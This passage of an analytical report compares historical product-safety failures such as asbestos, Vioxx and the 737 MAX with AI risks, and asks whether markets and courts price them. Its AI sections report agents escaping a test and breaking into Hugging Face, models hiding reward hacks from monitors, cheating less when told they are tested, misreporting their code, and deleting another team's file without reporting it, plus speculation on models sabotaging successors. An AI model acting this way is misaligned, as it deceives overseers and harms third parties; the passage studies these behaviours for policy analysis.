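| Boeing 737 MAX | October 2018, first crash | 2012, simulator test | March 2019, grounding | 4.5 months | Passengers and crew | Aviation authorities, foreign ones first |

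Some of these dates are debatable. The 1898 warning about asbestos looks credible partly in hindsight, and counting from the British factory survey of 1930 would cut the delay to 43 years. The 1922 entry for lead shows only that the company had heard the concern, since the company had no data on exhaust. The delay for the 737 MAX would be about seven years, longer than for Vioxx, if counted from when Boeing knew of the hazard, although the plane carried no passengers until 2017. But on any reasonable choice of dates, tobacco, asbestos and leaded gasoline took decades to correct, while Vioxx and the 737 MAX took less than ten years.

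### Comparing the cases

The effect of concealment is hard to judge because the manufacturers in all five cases concealed something, so there is no open manufacturer to compare them with. The 737 MAX case suggests that concealment can't delay correction for long once a harm is sudden and easy to trace. Boeing had kept important facts from the FAA and pilots, yet the FAA knew about the faulty sensor and the software within nine days of the first crash.

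Concealment delayed correction longer when only research could reveal the harm. The companies that removed the findings of tumors in mice from the Saranac report probably delayed the case against asbestos by several years. If Merck had started a suitable trial in April 2000, it might have withdrawn Vioxx almost three years sooner. The companies behind leaded gasoline funded most of the research on it for about 40 years.

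Leaded gasoline and asbestos help separate diffuse causation from latency. Lead harmed children within a few years, early enough for Needleman to measure the effect in first and second graders, so latency can't explain most of a 54-year delay. The main difficulty was that hardly any child looked poisoned. Asbestosis and mesothelioma can be clearly traced to asbestos, but they usually appear 10 to 40 years after exposure. Either diffuse causation or latency alone therefore seems able to delay correction for decades. The separation is imperfect, because asbestos also causes lung cancers that look like those from other causes.

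Diffuse causation delayed correction much less for Vioxx. Nobody could tell which heart attacks the drug had caused, but randomized trials exposed the risk within a few years. Drug companies have to run trials to get approval, whereas no law required anything similar for gasoline in 1923.

Harm to third parties also delayed correction less when a regulator had the power to act. Children who breathed the exhaust from leaded gasoline weren't buying it, so they couldn't put pressure on its makers by stopping, and the Surgeon General had no legal power to restrict the fuel in 1925. The passengers on the 737 MAX were not Boeing's customers either, but aviation authorities could ground the plane in a day.

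Public evidence of harm may not be enough to bring about correction, as with cigarettes. Smokers had strong evidence by 1957 and every reason to protect themselves, but lasting correction took at least another decade. Addiction, the industry's campaign of doubt and the failure of smokers' lawsuits all delayed it, but we can't tell from the five cases how much each contributed.

Whether a product needed federal approval before sale fits the table better than any feature of the harms. The three products corrected most slowly went on sale before any federal agency had to approve them, while the two corrected faster needed approval. Those two were also the most recent. Either difference could account for the shorter delays, and so could chance. If five products have different delays and three of them share some irrelevant feature, those three will be the slowest one time in ten, so anyone who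 checks several features is fairly likely to find one that fits by luck.

More cases would help only if they added the right combinations of features. Concealment, diffuse causation, latency and harm to third parties can combine in 16 ways, even if each is treated as either present or absent. Five cases cover at most five of those combinations, and no two of the five products differ in only one of these features.

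### Cases chosen because correction failed

A more serious objection is that these five products are famous because correction failed. Suppose that 1,000 products turn out to be dangerous and that markets or courts deal with 950 of them within a year. The other 50 would still be enough to fill histories like these, and a reader might conclude that markets never work. Five failures can show how correction breaks down, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

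The selection also weakens the comparison between features. If nine in ten manufacturers of dangerous products conceal evidence, concealment will appear in nearly every slow case even if it causes no delay, and it will be just as common in the fast ones.

The European Environment Agency has faced the same problem. All 14 case studies in its 2001 volume were about warnings that authorities had failed to act on. For its 2013 volume, it took advice on topics from several bodies, including the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy co-founded by Irving Selikoff, who had studied asbestos workers. It also invited authors who were already deeply involved in their subjects, such as Needleman on lead. This is a good way to find experts, but it is unlikely to produce a representative sample of cases.

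### Share prices after car recalls

Car recalls are a useful contrast because they are common enough to study without picking out the famous ones. In *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, an event study of 63 large American car recalls from 1975 to 1981, Jarrell and Peltzman (1985) found that the manufacturer's shares lost an average of about 2.5% in the two weeks around the announcement. Over a longer period, starting in 1967, the loss was about $200 per recalled car in 1981 dollars. General Motors' figures for 1982 imply that it spent about $35 per car on recalls. Investors therefore seemed to expect lost sales and lawsuits to cost several times as much as repairs. That would fit the research on reputational penalties, since a faulty car mostly endangers the manufacturer's own customers.

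Competitors' shares fell by 2.4% in the same weeks, almost as much as those of the company with the recall. If the recall caused both declines, a company gained little in the stock market from making safer cars than its rivals. Other bad news for the whole industry may also have caused part of the declines.

Later researchers doubted that the loss was so large. In a reply, *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) corrected the data and dropped recalls that overlapped with others, which left 29. An undergraduate thesis, *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices* (Stephan, 2018), reports that the average loss in this smaller sample was 0.31%, too small to distinguish from chance.

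In *The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior*, Bromiley and Marcus (1989) asked whether the losses would deter a manager. They identified 147 major recalls in four two-year periods between 1967 and 1983, and kept the 91 that *The Wall Street Journal* had not hinted at beforehand. On average, share prices recovered most of their losses after about a week. Significant losses were largely confined to Chrysler, which was financially weak, and to 1977 and 1978, when the safety regulator was unusually aggressive. A manager who watched only a few recalls would have seen no clear pattern. One Ford financial officer recalled that the company's shares dropped on the day a jury acquitted it in a case over the Pinto, a car with a notorious fuel-tank defect.

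Evidence from later decades is mixed. Stephan found no average effect on share prices in 201 recalls of more than 250,000 vehicles each between 1980 and 2016. Investors may not care about recalls, or they may expect so many that the cost is already in the share price, and an event study can't show which explanation is right. *Product Recalls and Security Prices* covers 1,460 recalls in various industries that US government agencies announced from 1990 to 2014, and reports significant falls in share prices around the announcements.

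Investors probably punish companies for some recalls, but the penalty is usually small and may depend on strict enforcement. Like the studies of polluters, this research leaves out harms that stay hidden.

### Tylenol and CT scanners

In the fall of 1982, someone put cyanide into Tylenol capsules in shops around Chicago, and seven people died. Johnson & Johnson, whose subsidiary made the drug, recalled about 31 million bottles within a week of the first deaths. Tylenol's share of the painkiller market fell from more than a third to less than a tenth, then largely recovered within about a year after the company introduced tamper-resistant packaging. In November 1982, federal regulators required such packaging for similar products.

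Tylenol and Vioxx were both popular painkillers from large drug companies. Buyers abandoned Tylenol after cyanide in its capsules killed seven people, but they kept taking Vioxx through tens of thousands of extra cases of heart disease. Cyanide kills quickly and shows up in a laboratory test, so investigators could trace every death to the capsules. Johnson & Johnson could also blame a criminal, which made it much easier for the company to be open about the danger than it was for Merck.

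Buyers can also push manufacturers toward safety when courts do not hold the manufacturers liable. Brookings' *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies* describes what happened after a Los Angeles hospital disclosed in October 2009 that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during CT brain scans. *The New York Times* published more than 20 articles on this and similar accidents over two years. Investigators mainly blamed the hospitals for setting up the scanners incorrectly, and courts cleared the manufacturers.

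The manufacturers responded anyway by adding dose displays and alarms and bringing back a long-shelved method of constructing images that could cut radiation by as much as 80% to 90%. Galasso and Luo found that patent applications related to radiation safety more than doubled from 2005–09 to 2010–15, relative to other technologies in the same field. Patents measure research effort, so the doubling doesn't show how much radiation patients avoided.

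The overdoses could be traced to particular scans, but any extra cancers from ordinary CT scans would appear years later and be spread across many patients. For about 30 years, manufacturers had used an imaging method that needed more radiation to produce better pictures. Doctors wanted fast, sharp images and tended to underestimate the dose. The overdoses led manufacturers to reduce the less visible risk from ordinary scans, which the market had tolerated for decades.

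### Penalties on weak evidence

Buyers and courts can also punish a safe product. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* notes that people tend to overestimate small risks of death, such as botulism, and underestimate large ones, such as heart disease.

Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, is the best-known case. About 30 million women took it before 1983, when Merrell Dow stopped selling it because of the cost of lawsuits and insurance. Parents claimed it had caused birth defects, but large studies found no such effect, and the company won nearly all the cases. In 2013 the FDA approved a drug with the same two active ingredients.

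Diffuse causation protected Merck and the lead industry, but it hurt Bendectin's maker. About 3% of babies have a major birth defect whatever their mothers take. Among 30 million pregnancies in which the mother took Bendectin, about 900,000 babies would be affected anyway, and each family could reasonably wonder whether the drug was responsible. A court that can't tell which people a harmful product injured may also struggle to rule out a harmless product as the cause of someone's injury.

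Cigarette companies also won nearly all their early cases, but they had enormous profits to defend. Bendectin was a small product for its manufacturer, so the cost of winning its cases was enough to make the company stop selling it. Liability lawsuits can therefore drive a safe product with modest sales off the market while a deadly but very profitable one stays on sale.

The evidence on silicone breast implants is less clear-cut. Many women with implants reported joint and body pain and blamed leaking silicone. The FDA restricted the implants in 1992, and lawsuits drove Dow Corning, a leading manufacturer, to file for bankruptcy in May 1995. In 1999 an Institute of Medicine committee found no good evidence that silicone implants caused disease throughout the body, so the main accusation was probably wrong. The FDA allowed the implants back on general sale in 2006. But they can rupture or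 harden, and researchers have since linked some textured ones to a rare lymphoma.

Lawsuits over implants also affected companies that made other medical devices. After Vitek, a maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990, patients filed more than 600 lawsuits against DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. The law generally protects suppliers of sound materials, but DuPont stopped supplying makers of permanent implants. In an industry survey, about 60% of polymer suppliers were also unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Pacemakers and heart valves required the same materials. Brookings reports Galasso and Luo's estimate that implant patenting fell about 35% below where it would have been had it grown as fast as patenting of other medical devices.

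During the same years, DuPont was expanding its production of PFOA, although it knew the chemical was in its neighbors' drinking water. PFOA made a large profit and nobody had sued over it yet, while implants made little and hundreds of people had sued over them. DuPont acted on what it expected each product to cost the company, which was a poor measure of the danger.

### How common are false alarms?

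The best-known attempt to count false alarms is Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume. It builds on an article they published with a colleague in 2007. They found 88 cases in which critics had accused regulators of overreacting, most of them in a handful of books and articles by such critics. They then checked each case against scientific reviews, preferring those by international bodies.

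They counted a case as a false alarm only if it met two conditions. Regulators had to have acted against a suspected risk, for example with a ban or a warning label, and there had to be at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. Their list of cases gives these totals:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
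| Alarm without regulation | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics overlooked other risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Warning labels on saccharin |

The other three false alarms were a vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976, restrictions on irradiated food, and a decision to plant extra corn in 1971 for fear of a crop disease. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them should not stop regulators from taking precautions.

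The number of false alarms is low partly because the standard of proof is so high. An alarm counts as false only if the substance is shown to be safe, which is rare. Hansen and Tickner note that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had placed only one substance in its category for things that probably do not cause cancer in humans. Robert Kehoe's rule treated uncertainty about lead as a reason to keep selling it. This method does the opposite, since uncertain cases don't count against the regulator. Without the 32 uncertain cases, false alarms make up 4 in 56, or 7%. If only the false alarms and the 28 real risks are counted, the share is one in eight.

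In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) also argued that, when identifying real risks, the original article sometimes treated a disputed statistical association as a proven cause, or a deliberately cautious regulatory assumption as a fact. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

The European Environment Agency is not neutral either. Its *More or less precaution?*, from the same 2013 volume, attributes opposition to precautionary regulation to "vested interests" and to scientists who demand too much proof. Anyone can check the published list, so this is no reason to dismiss the count, but a more skeptical author would probably have found more than four.

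These percentages don't measure how often regulators err in general, because the 88 cases are a list of critics' complaints rather than a sample of regulators' decisions. Acting on a false alarm can also be sensible. The swine flu program cost roughly $200 million, including lawsuits, and protected nobody because the epidemic never came. But Hansen and Tickner report that the 1957 flu pandemic cost $7 billion. On those figures, the program was worth the money if it had about a 3% chance of preventing a similar pandemic. The vaccine's side effects raise that threshold. By the time officials suspended the program, doctors had reported 107 cases of a rare nerve disease among Americans, and the disease was more common in people who had been vaccinated.

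The count also leaves out mistakes by buyers, investors and juries. Bendectin is listed among the alarms without regulation because its manufacturer withdrew it without an official ban. That category also includes the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that did cause serious infections, and the fear that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which led many British parents to refuse the vaccine after a 1998 study of 12 children.

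## Which of these features do AI risks share?

Each of the five products did one job, and most of its harm came from ordinary use or a single defect. One AI model can write software, answer medical questions and help a criminal, so "AI risk" covers harms with very different features. Four examples show the range:

- Unreliable output: a model gives its user a wrong answer or code that doesn't work.
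- Slow social harms: years of use by many people gradually change something, such as workers' skills, the job market or how much people rely on chatbots for company.
- Misuse: somebody uses a model to run a scam, break into computers or make a weapon.
- Dormant misalignment: a misaligned model pursues goals that its developer did not intend. It may behave well in tests and ordinary use, and cause harm only when a rare situation arises.

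| Risk | Can the buyer notice it? | Delay before the harm shows | Can anyone trace an injury to the model? | Who suffers | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable output | Often | Minutes to months | Usually | Mostly users | Cars that manufacturers recall |
| Slow social harms | Rarely | Years | Hardly ever | Users and everyone around them | Leaded gasoline |
| Misuse | No | Hours to months | Sometimes, from logs | Mostly third parties | Poisoned Tylenol |
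| Dormant misalignment | No | Unpredictable | Probably, if the records survive | Possibly anyone | Boeing 737 MAX |

The evidence for these risks is uneven. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) relied on an international scientific review that counted scams and unreliable output as established harms. The review found the evidence growing but still unclear for large job losses, AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

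The evidence on hacking has become much clearer since then. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models (InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026).

### What developers keep to themselves

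Bommasani and colleagues, writing at the request of California's governor, use tobacco to argue that AI developers should disclose more. Cigarette companies had researched the dangers of smoking themselves. They lobbied to keep the first warning on cigarette packs, which became compulsory in 1966, to a single line, whereas a bill in South Dakota would have required a skull and crossbones.

The California report concludes from this that policymakers and outside experts need to see developers' risk assessments, because developers know more than anyone else about what their models can do. It also concludes that outsiders need to check those assessments, because cigarette companies misled people even when good evidence was public. The second conclusion fits the history better, since cigarette sales recovered after the cancer studies had appeared in popular magazines. The report says it does not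 assume that AI companies share the motives of tobacco companies.

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) argues that technology companies already bury inconvenient findings. Four employees of Meta, the owner of Facebook, told Congress that the company had deleted evidence of harm to children. They also alleged that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data about children who used its virtual-reality headsets. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy. If the employees are right, Meta made much the same choice as the DuPont executives who put off studying PFOA until someone sued the company.

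A company can also bias research without hiding any of it. In one study, Meta counted a result as a benefit to users' well-being if the probability of getting it by chance was below 10%. Its joint studies with academics on the 2020 US election used a stricter standard. In one of them, votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6% among people who left the platform. The probability of getting this result by chance was 1.5%, or 7.6% after a correction for testing many outcomes at once, so the researchers did not treat it as significant. The correction is good practice, but 7.6% would have met the threshold Meta used in the well-being study.

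Most of this evidence concerns social media, and a few leaks can't show how common such practices are. AI developers also have less control over outside research in one respect, because anyone can buy access to a chatbot and test it. But developers control the data on how people use their chatbots, and they decide who may examine unreleased models.

One dispute over unreleased evidence concerns how much AI is speeding up AI research. Faster research could leave people less time to find faults in each model before its successor arrives. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let the nonprofit evaluator METR examine internal data on this question. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company's stated aim was to remove "confidential information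 that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions.

A committee of British MPs asked Anthropic for the unredacted text, and the company refused. Its head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), accepted in a letter on December 4 that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. White also said the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and that most of the acceleration probably came from using AI for research.

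These redactions are very different from the deletion of mouse tumors from the Saranac report. They concern the pace of research, not injuries, METR disclosed them, and the stated reason is plausible. Helping rivals move faster could be dangerous. But readers can't check which redactions protect trade secrets and which remove facts that would have alarmed them, and some may do both. In 1962, the R. J. Reynolds chemist Alan Rodgman gave a similar mix of reasons why the company had left data unpublished.

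Anthropic's public wording was also more confident than its private wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of an August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and considered that more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

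The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but the public version left out a doubt that the company had recorded privately. Merck's press releases about Vioxx made the same omission. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

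Concealment matters least for unreliable output, which customers can often discover for themselves. It matters more for slow social harms and dormant misalignment, where much of the best evidence is in usage data and internal tests.

### Companies that advertise the danger

In another respect, AI companies behave quite unlike cigarette companies. VandeHei and Allen (2026) write in their Axios column, *Behind the Curtain*, that no industry has ever documented its own foreseeable risks so loudly. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly warned that AI is dangerous, whereas cigarette companies used the Frank Statement to reassure smokers.

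Some of the warnings are quite specific. Bommasani and colleagues cite several from 2025:

- OpenAI reported in April that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.
- Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an alert threshold for helping with serious cyberattacks.
- Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

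Nothing comparable happened with the five products. For example, Boeing did not announce before the first 737 MAX crash that a single faulty sensor might push the plane's nose down.

Lawsuits could discourage AI companies from speaking openly about dangers. Product liability often depends on whether a company knew of a danger or could have foreseen it, so more candid companies create more evidence against themselves. VandeHei and Allen expect company lawyers to push hard for less candor. They also give the opposing argument, that companies could cite their frequent warnings and their efforts to protect users as a defense.

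This is a prediction, and the column names no company that has softened its warnings because its lawyers advised it to. Silence would not fully protect a company in court, since *Borel* made ignorance a poor excuse for asbestos manufacturers. Still, a company could easily keep warning about AI in general while writing less about the faults of the model it is selling. General warnings don't help a buyer choose between models and are unlikely to reduce the company's sales much.

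### A product that misreports its own conduct

None of the five products described its own behavior. A chemist measuring the tar in cigarette smoke did not have to worry that the cigarette would burn differently in a laboratory. Volkswagen's diesel cars came closer to posing that problem, because their software reduced emissions when it detected an official test, but engineers had deliberately written it to do that.

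Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and agents summarize what they have done. Developers and customers use both to check a model's behavior, especially for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines a small training run, unconnected to any product, in which the training put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent over the run, while signs of hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. At the start the model did not mention 11.2% of its hacks, and by the end it did not mention 36.4%. If the 26% rise applies to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start:

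| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks it did not mention | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

The number of silent hacks roughly quadrupled during the run, but anyone monitoring it by counting suspicious words would have concluded that the model was becoming much more honest. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the pressure caused the change.

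A model may also behave differently when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts. When the instructions began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. With the same line, the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

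Fable 5.2 cheated on almost none of the tasks in the same researcher's larger benchmark. At first, peralice assumed the automatic graders had flagged the few cases by mistake, because the model's descriptions of its work seemed honest. peralice then looked more closely and found that some descriptions gave slightly different numbers from the code, and that the differences materially changed what the code did. The research took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. But it shows how a model's account of its work can mislead an expert who is looking for cheating.

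This matters for courts as well as testers. Lawsuits over cigarettes, asbestos, PFOA and Vioxx could draw on internal documents because people at the companies had noticed the dangers and written about them. If a model misleads its own developer, there may be no such documents, and the harm can stay hidden without anyone at the company concealing it. Investigators could still compare the model's reports with its code and the logs of its actions, which is how peralice caught the discrepancy.

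### Who gets hurt, and who can prove it

Unreliable output mostly has the features of an ordinary faulty product. A programmer whose code crashes knows within minutes, and a lawyer can look up a case that a chatbot has cited. Errors are harder to notice in advice that only an expert could judge, so a patient who gets a plausible but wrong explanation of a symptom may never find out.

Misuse mostly injures people who have no dealings with the developer. The victim of an AI-written scam can't put pressure on the developer by cancelling a subscription, and the scammer is probably satisfied with the product. Agents can also harm outsiders when the customer means well. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a safety test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still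 using and finished without filing a report, so the person who assigned the task would have seen only that there was more space.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend concentrating on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. That is a sensible way to set policy, but in court it creates the same problem as Vioxx did. If scammers would succeed 1,000 times a year without AI and 1,500 times with it, AI accounts for a third of the cases, so no victim could meet a 50% standard of proof from the totals alone. The developer's logs may show which scammers used its model and how, evidence that Vioxx patients never had. Logs are much less useful for models people can download and run on their own computers, because the developer never sees how people use them.

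Slow social harms are the hardest to trace. Someone who loses a job can't easily tell whether the cause was AI, a weak economy or a bad manager. Researchers also struggle to find people unaffected by a popular technology, as they did with lead once everybody had absorbed some. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that experiments on social media therefore usually ask users to take a short break. A break of a few weeks is unlikely to reverse a harm that built up over years, and the volunteers still live among people who use the platform. Such an experiment may find no effect on individuals even if the effect on society is large.

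### Slow disease or dormant defect?

A misaligned model might resemble asbestos in a worker's lungs or the software on the 737 MAX. The software is the simpler comparison. Its defect caused no fatal accident until a sensor failed, and a misaligned model could likewise pass every test if none included the situation that triggers its bad behavior. Developers who found the fault before that situation arose could prevent all of the harm.

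Heavy use quickly exposes some rare faults that testing misses. Suppose a model does something dangerous at random in one conversation out of 100,000. A test of 1,000 conversations has only about a 1% chance of catching it. But if customers have 10 million conversations a day, the fault will appear about 100 times on the first day. A fleet of a few hundred airliners makes far fewer flights a day, so rare faults take longer to appear.

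This calculation doesn't work if the trigger is a particular opportunity. A model that would misbehave only if it controlled a company's security systems, with nobody watching, would not do so while answering any number of homework questions. Its excellent record in ordinary use would tell people little about the danger. Such opportunities will become more common as people give models more responsibility.

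Harm from misalignment could also build up unnoticed, like a slow disease, because models now help to build other models. A misaligned model might write flawed training data for its successor, or weaken the tests that are supposed to catch the flaw. Withdrawing the first model would then no longer be enough. It's uncertain how easily a fault could spread this way, and developers could limit the danger by independently checking each contribution a model makes. But if METR is right that AI accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, developers there would have a great deal of work to check.

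A developer can easily withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, since it can turn the model off in less time than regulators needed to ground the 737 MAX. A model that people have downloaded is more like asbestos in old buildings, because it remains in use after the developer stops supplying it.

AI's slow social harms have the usual delay between exposure and harm, but they are harder to study because the product keeps changing. A five-year study of chatbot users would describe models that nobody sells any more. Developers could reply, perhaps truthfully, that the new models are safer. Cigarette makers made the same claim, misleadingly, when they introduced filters. Even quick research goes out of date. Four days before publishing the results on Fable 5.2, peralice had written that models often don't stop cheating when a test is obvious.

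### A disaster with no second round

The five products killed a great many people, but enough people and institutions survived to study the deaths, sue the companies and change the rules. Failure to learn from the first 737 MAX crash led to a second, which killed 157 people, and regulators then grounded the plane. After some AI disasters, this kind of correction may be impossible. Someone might use a model to help release an engineered virus that kills much of humanity, or people might permanently lose control of systems more capable than themselves.

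If a disaster of that kind left no court to hear a claim, the company's probability of paying, and therefore its expected penalty, would be zero, however guilty it was. Courts would survive a smaller catastrophe, but the company could be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages. A company worth $500 billion that caused $10 trillion of damage could pay for at most a twentieth of the harm.

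Robert Kehoe's rule of waiting for proof of harm would be disastrous if applied to AI, because the proof might be the catastrophe itself. Bommasani and colleagues quote the international review's description of an "evidence dilemma". If governments act on limited evidence, their measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or even make it impossible to reduce the risk. Past false alarms show that unnecessary measures can be expensive too, though a society can usually repeal a bad rule.

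How much weight this deserves depends on how likely such disasters are, which experts dispute. In 2025 some thought societal-scale harm from AI was decades away, while others thought it could come within months. Smaller failures may also come first and serve as warnings. The 737 MAX had such a failure on the flight from Bali, but the next crew did not learn what had saved the plane. The break-in at Hugging Face was a far more public warning. It can help make hacking agents safer, but it may not help with an engineered virus, because a warning is useful mainly against disasters with a similar cause.

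### The case that markets will correct AI

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it. In their view, companies are slow to adopt new technology where mistakes are dangerous. A system has to work well on less important tasks before anyone trusts it with more important ones, so most faults should appear while the stakes are low. They treat deception by models as an important engineering problem that developers can work on, rather than a reason to expect catastrophe.

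Several facts support this view. Customers dislike unreliable models and can often switch to a rival within a day, whereas an airline unhappy with Boeing would have had to wait years for planes from Airbus. Chatbots and agents also leave detailed records, while asbestos manufacturers had no automatic record of who had inhaled their fibres. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that technology companies routinely collect data on their users, which makes these companies more likely than most to come across harms.

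Outside testing is also much faster than epidemiology. Doll and Hill had to wait for British doctors to die, but a tester can run a new model through thousands of tasks in a few days. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published independent test results on reward hacking. Faisal reports that the test puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. According to InternetUA, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each hacked in 4.1% of cases and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%.

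Results like these address the problem in Akerlof's model, where buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. A business that wants honest agents can now compare them before it pays, and a developer with a good score can charge for it. Smokers in the early 1950s had nothing similar and had to rely on advertisements to compare filters.

But buyers and testers can only reward what they see. If customers leave when they catch a model cheating, its developer profits whether the model cheats less or only cheats less visibly. Google's training run showed, on a small scale, that pressure on visible signs can lead to less visible cheating. Market pressure is therefore likely to work well against unreliable output, but much less well against slow social harms, misuse that hurts people who aren't customers, or a model that behaves well until a rare opportunity arises.

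The argument about gradual adoption also does not apply to AI developers, who already use their own models for research and have strong commercial reasons not to wait. A hidden fault in a model used this way could affect every later model.

Even measurements of visible cheating are still rough. Gray Swan found that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of cases, but on peralice's benchmark, which uses different tasks, it cheated about 30% of the time. A company considering buying the model can't tell from either number how often it would cheat on the company's own work.

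## Do investors, insurers and courts put a price on AI risk today?

Independent tests can help buyers avoid models that visibly cheat, but buyers have little reason to pay extra for other people's safety. Investors, insurers and courts could make developers bear the cost of harming them. They have begun to do so for some AI harms, mainly those that hurt the company itself or give an identifiable victim grounds to sue.

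### Share prices

*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) tests whether investors demand a higher return for holding shares that are sensitive to news about AI risk. Shen searched 387,051 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 and found 7,787 that contained words for both AI and risk. Shen then used a statistical model to group the vocabulary of those articles into 18 recurring topics, dropped four that had little to do with AI harms, and matched the other 14 to an MIT classification of AI risks with seven broad categories.

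This produced daily measures of news about privacy and security, misinformation, misuse, and economic and environmental harm. Shen estimated how strongly each share responded to unexpected news of each kind, then compared the later returns of the shares that responded most and least.

Only the misinformation measure made a reliable difference to returns. The fifth of shares most sensitive to it earned about 0.5% a month more than the least sensitive fifth, after adjusting for other known influences. Without the adjustment, the gap was 0.43% and could plausibly have been due to chance.

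The label "misinformation" is misleading, though. The measure came from a single topic about elections, government policy and AI regulation, and many of its peaks coincided with events such as the passage of the EU's AI Act. Shen suggests it tracks how clear AI policy is. If so, investors wanted compensation for holding shares that do badly when the rules are uncertain, and were not penalizing companies for spreading falsehoods.

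The result may also be fragile. In the month after Shen sorted the shares, the difference in sensitivity between the top and bottom groups shrank to about a twentieth of its earlier size, so most of the original difference was probably noise. The finding held in all 30 versions of a further test, but they reused the same shares and news.

Shen could not test whether investors price the risk of system safety failures, the category that would include a misaligned model, because no newspaper topic matched that category closely enough to produce a measure. The sample did contain relevant articles, including one about human extinction, so the missing result is not evidence that investors ignore the danger.

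Even with a perfect measure, Shen's method couldn't show whether share prices already reflect the expected costs of harm, because Shen looked only for extra returns. Suppose investors learn that a developer worth $100 billion will probably lose $2 billion in lawsuits. Its shares should fall by 2% at once and then earn a normal return. The owners would have paid for the harm, but Shen would find no extra return. Investors who hold many companies can spread such losses, so they don't need a higher return to accept them.

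An event study can detect that kind of one-time fall, but the evidence on AI incidents is thin. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) found that AI incidents at five American financial firms cost their shareholders an average of 21%. Merck's shares fell by about 27% when it withdrew Vioxx, and it's hard to believe that a typical AI incident is almost as damaging. In a sample of five, one firm that was already in trouble could account for much of the average.

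In the two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, companies with poor environmental, social and governance scores did 4 percentage points worse than companies with good ones, after allowing for how much each stood to gain from AI (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026, *The Social Risks of Generative AI*). Scores for data privacy and security mattered most. This suggests that investors expect some AI harms to cost companies money, although Shen found no reliable premium for privacy news over a much longer period. Companies with low scores also differ from others in many ways, any of which could have affected the result over only two weeks.

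Accidents do not seem to have moved the AI industry's shares as a whole. In *Measuring AI Driven Risk with Stock Prices*, Campos Martins looked for events that moved AI companies' shares but not the rest of the market, and found acquisitions, product launches, and new regulations and policies. But such a search might miss an accident at one company. Nobody can run an event study of OpenAI's shares around the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI was still private.

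### What companies tell investors

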